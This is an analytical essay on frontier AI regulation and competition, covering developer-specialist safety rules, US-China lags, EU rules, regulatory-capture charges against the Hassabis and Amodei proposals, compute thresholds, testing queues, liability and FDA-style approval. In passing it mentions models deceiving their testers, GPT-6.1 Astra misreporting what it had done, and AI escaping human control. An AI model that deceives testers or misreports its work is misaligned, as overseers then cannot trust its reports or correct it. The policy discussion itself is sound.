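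The rule on both companies doubles safety and raises each company's profit by a third. They could earn this much without a rule if both did the extra work, but neither would, because each pays the full cost of the safety it adds and gets only half the revenue from it. A promise to add 0.5 each wouldn't hold. Once the developer had added its 0.5, the specialist could add only 0.25 and earn 0.313. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than it earned without any agreement.

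This gives companies a reason to ask for regulation other than hurting rivals. A developer might support a rule because it makes a business partner keep its side of a bargain. But both companies gain only because customers pay for safety. If customers can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, a strict rule may only add costs.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies choose both safety and performance. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist still backfired, and the rules that helped both companies applied to them about equally.

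A specialist may be able to fix less in practice than in the model. A medical software company can test its product's advice on drug doses, but it probably can't remove a general AI model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen. If the developer left that knowledge in, a strict rule on the specialist might drive it out of business without making anyone safer. SB 53 avoids this problem by regulating the company that trains the frontier model.

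### Stricter in one country

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't have to wait for this approval. If they kept improving while American companies waited, the restriction would narrow the Americans' lead.

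*Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, makes a similar argument about European rules. It says that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours, a year's work for about 355 engineers, complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. The law covered five American companies and only one Chinese service. Meanwhile, Chinese language models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

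The Meta figure shows that European rules can be expensive, but the rest of the evidence only weakly suggests that they helped China. The EU couldn't enforce the AI Act's stricter duties on general-purpose models until August 2026, so those duties can hardly explain DeepSeek's success 19 months earlier. And the largest Chinese gains were in developing countries, not Europe. R1 was cheap and anyone could download it, which seems a better explanation.

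European rules have delayed some American products. ITIF reports that Microsoft launched its AI assistant late in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the Digital Markets Act. Google opened its Bard chatbot to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but did not open it to users in the EU until July, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new open-weight models that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. European developers could instead use Qwen2-VL from Alibaba or Pixtral from the French company Mistral.

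Meta's decision is the clearest example here of followers getting a chance, and one of them was European. But none of the three delays came from a rule about catastrophic risk, so they are better evidence of what privacy and competition laws can do than of what a frontier safety law would do.

### How far foreign followers can escape

A follower can avoid a country's rules only if it doesn't need that country's customers. The EU AI Act applies to models offered in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a Chinese company selling there has the same duties as an American one. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that a company facing a strict law can comply, leave the market or try to supply customers from a place with looser rules. Supplying them from abroad is easier with software than with cars, which officials can stop at a port. Governments can respond by extending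 their laws to conduct abroad, as the United States and the EU have done with price-fixing.

Open-weight models are harder to control. Regulators can question a European company that runs a downloaded copy, but they may struggle to collect a fine from a developer with no staff or property in Europe.

Some followers, wherever they are based, will escape the EU's stricter duties because their models take less computation to train. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter as many, so it would fall below the EU's threshold.

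A strict rule can also affect products sold outside the jurisdiction that wrote it. After the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on its iPhones worldwide instead of making a separate European version. An AI developer that wanted to sell one model everywhere might meet the EU's standard in all its markets. It would then bear the cost of European rules even when competing in Brazil against a company that didn't sell in Europe. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that either the EU or the United States will impose its AI rules on the world. They expect national regimes to stay mostly separate, with occasional cooperation.

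China also regulates AI, although ITIF says that Chinese companies face "no comparable burden at home". Since August 2023, companies offering chatbots to the Chinese public have generally had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. These rules deal largely with content, including political speech, and don't cover services offered only abroad. They add to a Chinese developer's costs at home but don't necessarily slow its releases elsewhere.

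Limited access to chips also reduces what a follower can gain from an American delay. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips, so a Chinese developer can't always speed up when its rivals stop. Lancieri and colleagues expect chip shortages to be easier to solve than shortages of good training data, but building advanced chip factories takes expertise that few companies have.

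Followers also learn from leaders' published research and by distilling their models. Suppose a Chinese developer trails US developers by four months, and a US rule delays every American release by one month. If the follower relies only on its own research, its lag falls to three months. If it improves only by copying released American models, it has to wait a month longer for each one, so its lag stays at four months. A real follower's lag would probably be between three and four months.

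Anthropic withdrew its models for 19 days in June, about a sixth of the average lag between closed and open-weight models, so a follower that far behind couldn't have caught up in that time. A year-long halt that applied only to American companies would last three times as long as that lag, which could give a follower time to catch up.

American companies have a reason to warn that a rule will help China even when it would delay them very little. According to Lancieri and colleagues, technology companies used the innovation race to help persuade California's governor to veto SB 1047 in 2024. The argument may still be right, but anyone who makes it should estimate how long the rule would delay American companies and identify which Chinese developers it would not bind.

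## Do safety rules protect the leading AI companies, and can they be written so that they do not?

American AI companies warn that strict rules would help China, while domestic critics argue that the companies themselves would benefit from those rules. This criticism grew during 2026, when the heads of several leading developers began asking for regulation.

### What Hassabis and Amodei proposed

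In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test frontier models before release. He based the idea on FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority), a private organization that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, and that companies would supply most of the computing power and skilled staff. Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations.

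Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a government agency instead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration and says it could block a model's release from its first day. In September Amodei also called for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for governments and industry to control the pace of development together. On November 30 he set out five principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details. Companies at or near the frontier would have to:

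- assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it
- accept tests and audits by the government or by testers it licenses, with the authorities able to stop release, training or internal use
- give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees
- wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, or longer if an agency extends the wait
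- meet safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability

Amodei opposes a general pause, which some critics say makes the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### The charge of regulatory capture

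David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, calls Amodei's plan obvious regulatory capture. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote in a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). He also thinks the plan could not work for the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

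He also objects to the proposed threshold for frontier models. In October he wrote that Anthropic had drafted a bill, then circulating in Congress, that treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model. He said some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later added that a start-up that fine-tuned an open-weight model above that threshold would "presumably" take on every duty in the bill, as OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reported.

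Sacks's third complaint, which also applies to Hassabis's plan, is about delay. He calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI" because he expects models to wait for tests as drivers wait for licenses. In remarks quoted by Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he argues that aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, and that China would win in the meantime.

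Other critics worry more about who would hold the power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that if rules cover only companies with large legal teams, those companies will write the rules and shut out newcomers. He also asks who would control the officials who could switch off an AI system, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) claims that the outside evaluators would come from a network of organizations tied to Anthropic and its backers.

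In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are trying to escape the law that applies to everyone else. She points to their requests for immunity from laws against collusion, a regulator of their own and an end to state AI laws.

### What the companies reply

Amodei says that whether safety rules protect the leading companies depends on the rule. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies down, according to Fortune (2026). The framework Anthropic published in June uses thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, The Decoder reported. A start-up that sells a scheduling assistant would presumably fall well below them.

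Supporters of regulation also argue that the leaders would bear most of the delay. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He has also said Anthropic probably lost a significant part of its lead by holding back Mythos from February to June.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* questions the delay because nobody outside Anthropic can check either the original training date or the new one. But it accepts that some delay occurred, since Anthropic disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the postponement became news. That might mean investors didn't expect it to cost much, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

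A company can benefit from a rule that also prevents real harm. Workplace safety rules gave unionized factories an advantage over their rivals, but unguarded machines were still dangerous. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Employees who own shares would lose money if that happened, so commercial interest is a poor explanation for their view. But their sincerity doesn't show that any particular rule is well designed.

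### Which rules the companies supported

The response to SB 1047 in 2024 suggests that large developers don't generally want rules to keep out small rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, whose compute threshold spared nearly every start-up. Anthropic asked for changes and then told California's governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the newcomer xAI, supported the bill.

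The companies disagreed again over SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. According to The Decoder, Sacks accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of driving state rules that hurt start-ups, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the accusation "perplexing". Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

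Technology companies helped weaken the RAISE Act before it took effect. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, listed nine organizations that praised it. Broadband Breakfast noted that the list did not include the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta.

This record is easier to explain by what each rule would do to each company than by whether the company is big or small. SB 1047 would have let the state seek damages after a catastrophe, while SB 53 mainly required by law what the leading developers already did. OpenAI and Google became more favorable to regulation in 2026, when they had also become more worried about their own models. Anthropic's position has been more consistent, but that could reflect its beliefs, its lower cost of compliance or both.

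Hassabis's plan also drew support from outside the leading laboratories. Fortune reported that the heads of Block and Box, neither of which trains frontier models, endorsed it. Companies that buy AI would normally object to a rule they expected to reduce competition among their suppliers, though the two executives may not have studied the proposal closely.

The companies' position on open-weight models is harder for them to explain. In July 2026 Nvidia organized a public letter against restricting such models, which compete with closed ones at much lower prices. OpenAI and Google were not among the first signers but signed a few days later. Anthropic was not among the first signers either, and did not join them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) argues that Anthropic opposes a ban but wants to prohibit what makes the models useful.

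Open-weight developers cannot meet some safety duties. They can test a model before release, but they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded or monitor how those copies are used. A rule that required either would exclude them from the market, even if that was not its purpose. Such a rule might still be justified for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the model could not be recalled after release. For a less dangerous model, the same rule would give closed developers a large advantage while adding little safety.

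### Whom a waiting period slows

During Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days, a developer could sell its new model but could not use it to make the next one more capable. It could continue its research with older models.

Suppose a new model makes research 50% faster than the old one, and a developer waits 90 days before using it. In that time, the developer does three months of work with the old model, when the new one would have let it do the equivalent of four and a half. It can make up the missing month and a half of work in one month at the new speed, so the wait delays its research by about a month.

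The effect on competition depends on who has to wait. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, a follower four months behind closes the gap to three. The follower can also use the leader's new model during the leader's wait, if the terms of sale allow it. If every developer has to wait when its own model reaches the same capability, the follower loses about a month too, and the gap returns to four. Neither version lengthens the lead in this example. A wait could lengthen it if the regulator extended the wait for followers but not for the leader, so the grounds for an extension need to be public.

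Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself, with safety and security research exempt. By the same arithmetic, it loses about five days for each new frontier model. The company also decides which research counts as safety work, and many projects could plausibly be classified either way. Finding out why a model makes mistakes, for instance, can make it both safer and more capable.

### Drawing the line

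A threshold based on company size addresses Sacks's point about fixed costs, but it can discourage companies from growing past it. If crossing $500 million in revenue adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, a company with a 15% profit margin needs about $33 million in extra revenue to cover them, so it might prefer to stay below the threshold. But a company that triples its revenue every year would grow by that much in about three weeks, so few successful AI companies would have a reason to hold back. Phasing in the duties would reduce the problem further.

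Computation alone is a poor measure of who is at the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. OhmyNews had put frontier models at around 10^27 and concluded that a 10^25 threshold was 100 times too low. Kaplan's disclosure weakens that argument. It also gives Anthropic a reason to want the lower threshold other than hurting start-ups, since a higher one could miss frontier models. But a 10^25 threshold will cover more companies as chips get cheaper, which is Sacks's main concern.

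A law can deal with both problems by covering only companies that exceed both a low compute threshold and a high spending threshold. This would cover a rich developer with an efficient model and leave out a start-up that trained one large model. The spending threshold would also cover a well-funded newcomer before it has revenue. But a company can move spending to a partner or a subsidiary, and one that distills a rival's model can get close to the frontier cheaply. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Any exemption for small companies leaves some of that risk in place.

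Fine-tuning needs its own rule. California and the FRONTIER Act count the computation used for fine-tuning toward their thresholds, so a start-up that slightly adjusts a very large open-weight model might count as its developer. Under either law, a start-up with low revenue would avoid the heaviest duties, but not all of them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer a better solution. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible as a developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. However, this threshold can miss modifications that remove a model's safeguards, because doing so can take only a small amount of training.

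State laws complicate these exemptions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. At a December panel, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued that inconsistent state requirements are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His point is fair, even though CCIA's members include large companies. States could avoid most of the problem by adopting the same definitions and size thresholds, even if they imposed different duties on companies above those thresholds.

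### Testing without a queue

Sacks is right that a shortage of testers could turn a short review into a long one. In a simple model of a queue, where submissions arrive at random and the length of tests varies, the average time from submission to result is

W = 1 / (c − a)

where c is the number of models the testers can finish in a month and a is the number that developers submit. If the testers can finish five and developers submit four, the average is one month. At 4.8 submissions a month it rises to five months, longer than the average lag between closed and open-weight models earlier in 2026. If the testers could finish eight a month, four submissions would take about a week each.

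A government therefore needs more testing capacity than it expects to use. Licensing several private evaluators would provide that capacity faster than building one public laboratory, but it would also let developers look for the most lenient evaluator. Anthropic's June framework includes a system meant to prevent this by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, The Decoder reports. Assignment works only if there are enough good evaluators, and few organizations have tested a frontier model. A regulator could save capacity by exempting models no more capable than ones it has already examined, but developers would then argue over what counts as more capable.

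Publishing the test standards in advance would help followers most. The FDA approved heart devices faster after it published its criteria, and rival telephone makers could design products to meet the FCC's limits. But AI developers can tune a model to a test if its questions are public. A regulator could publish what it will test and the passing score while keeping the questions secret. The questions would leak eventually, so the regulator would have to keep writing new ones.

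When a regulator has a deadline for reviewing a model, the rule for a missed deadline matters as much as the deadline's length. If the developer may then release the model, delay can't become an unofficial ban, but an overworked agency may let a dangerous model through. If the model stays blocked, the deadline gives the developer little protection. Amodei's waiting period seems closer to the second rule, because an agency could extend it.

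Deadlines can also make reviewers rush. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's deadlines had more safety problems afterwards, although FDA staff disputed the data. One compromise is to let a regulator extend a review once, for a fixed time, if it publishes a specific reason. That would protect a small company's cash better than an open-ended review and still leave time to investigate a serious fault.

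### Who pays and who judges

Suppose ten developers equally share the $200 million annual cost of a testing body. Each pays $20 million, which is 40% of revenue for a company that sells $50 million a year and 0.03% for one that sells $70 billion. If they instead pay in proportion to their AI spending, which totals $150 billion, a start-up that spends $1 billion pays about $1.3 million and a leader that spends $50 billion pays about $67 million.

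The proportional fee protects the start-up, but one company then supplies a third of the body's budget, and the body might hesitate to block that company's next model. The law can reduce this pressure by fixing the fee in advance, so that no company can withhold it. Congress could fund the body instead, but it could also cut the funding after a company complained.

Under Hassabis's plan, companies would supply the computing power. If Google provided the machines, other developers might have to load their unreleased models onto a competitor's equipment. Testing each model at its own developer's site would avoid that, though the developer could then watch the tests.

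AI evaluation is a small field, and many of its experts have worked for AI companies or taken grants from the same donors, though Hot Air's claim about a closed network of evaluators is too sweeping. Anthropic's framework would bar financial ties between a developer and its evaluator. The law could also require evaluators to disclose their other funders and rotate between companies. Strict rules like these would leave fewer qualified people eligible, which would lengthen the queue for evaluations.

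Evaluators also need enough access to make a judgment. Mowshowitz says Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that audits will have much effect unless someone decides in advance what a company must do if it fails one. Otherwise, a company could publish an impressive risk report and continue as before.

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new expert agency that would enforce safety testing and encourage competition. An agency with both duties would have to consider how a testing rule affects new companies. But the duties will sometimes conflict, and a company that fails a test could invoke the agency's duty to promote competition. The FAA had to promote aviation as well as make it safe until 1996, when Congress ended that dual role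 after a fatal crash.

### Permission to cooperate

Antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less or to delay new products. A voluntary agreement to slow AI development could break that rule, which is why companies want legal protection and why Teachout distrusts the request.

Permission could cover sharing test methods, warnings about security threats and reports of dangerous behavior, but not prices, customers or wages. A government official could attend the meetings and publish a summary. This arrangement would work well for safety information because companies can discuss how a model deceived its testers without discussing what they charge for it.

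It works less well for an agreement about pace. In Choi and colleagues' example, two developers that both waited to test their models earned 29% more than two that raced. A cartel would also raise profits, so a regulator couldn't use profits to distinguish a safety agreement from a cartel. It would need evidence that the companies used the time for safety work and that the danger justified the delay. A law that ordered the wait would avoid this problem because companies wouldn't need an agreement with their rivals. Developers could lobby Congress together for such a law, because American antitrust law generally protects lobbying even when the result would hurt competitors.

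### Liability in place of approval

Liability is attractive to people who fear both queues and capture, because a careful small company pays nothing unless something goes wrong.

But liability favors companies with few assets. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A developer that can pay in full faces an expected cost of $100 million. A developer with $50 million in assets can lose only that much, so its expected cost is $500,000. The smaller company has much less reason to be careful, and it can undercut a rival that spends on safety.

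Compulsory insurance would make the small company face more of the risk. A fair premium for full coverage would cost it at least $100 million a year, which would keep most start-ups out. Insurers also lack a record of past AI catastrophes to base the premium on. Capping the required coverage would make the insurance affordable but leave the public exposed to losses above the cap.

Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability and says that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. This counts somewhat against the view that he wants rules for Anthropic's benefit, since an incumbent would gain a lot from such protection. Rogers's study of medical devices suggests that this kind of protection can also reduce safety, because injuries fell after some device makers lost the legal protection that came with FDA clearance.

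### When AI does the paperwork

AI may make some rules cheaper to follow. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier of the Institute for Law & AI argue that future AI systems could do many compliance tasks cheaply and with little supervision. An AI system might draft a safety report or search records for incidents a company must disclose.

One proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that puts a rule into effect only once automation has brought the cost of compliance below a set level. For example, Congress could pass an audit rule that costs $5 million a year to follow today and set the trigger at $1 million. A company with $50 million in revenue would then spend 2% of its revenue on compliance when the rule took effect, instead of 10%. The savings would matter little to the leading companies, so the trigger mainly helps small ones.

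However, someone has to measure the cost of compliance, and every company that dislikes the rule has a reason to exaggerate it. The danger may also arrive before the rule is triggered. A regulator would need to check the AI's work, including any safety reports, because GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done. A small company might also have to buy its compliance software from the leader it competes with.

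Automation can lower the cost of paperwork, but it can't shorten a wait that the law sets in days. Faster AI research may even make the wait more burdensome, because if developers progress twice as fast, a 90-day wait holds back twice as much work.

Congress could instead let the wait end once the developer had completed a list of tests, which automation would speed up. But Amodei's wait is meant to give human researchers time to study a new model before it helps build the next one, and faster tests would not make people read or think faster.

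### Would drug-style approval suit AI?

Full approval regulation would go further than Amodei's plan to let the government block a dangerous model. Daniel Carpenter, whose research on the FDA explains why later drugs wait longer, examined approval regulation for AI with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define it as regulation that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a license depend on the results. They conclude that it would fit frontier AI badly if applied simply.

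It is hard to define the product that an AI license would cover. A pill has the same ingredients in every bottle, but a developer can change an AI model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools. If each change needed approval, developers would put off improvements, including safety fixes. If changes didn't need approval, the model in use would soon differ from the one that was licensed. Incumbents can also benefit from getting a new product approved as a version of an old one, as Boeing did with its amended certificates.

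Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. In a drug trial, researchers know roughly which harms to look for and can estimate how often they occur, but nobody can run a trial on 3,000 people to find out how often an AI system escapes human control. More testing helps only if the tests resemble the situation that causes the harm.

Unlike a bad drug, which mainly harms the people who take it, a stolen AI model could also harm people who have never used AI. The theft could happen before the developer applied to sell anything, so a review before sale would come too late. Amodei's proposal to assess models before training and internal use deals with this better than an FDA-style license would, but it would also give officials a say over much more of a company's work.

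Several companies may share responsibility for what an AI product does, including the one that trains the model and the one whose computers run it. A drug company has more control over its product, so the FDA can hold one applicant responsible.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval for AI. They expect governments to learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods, which could solve some of these problems. Whether governments develop tests before or after they require approval would affect competition. If they required approval now, the first applicants would have to help the regulator work out what counts as evidence, as the makers of the first high-risk medical devices did, and only a rich company could afford the wait. If they began with published tests and shared reports, later applicants of any size would know what they had to prove before they needed a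 license.
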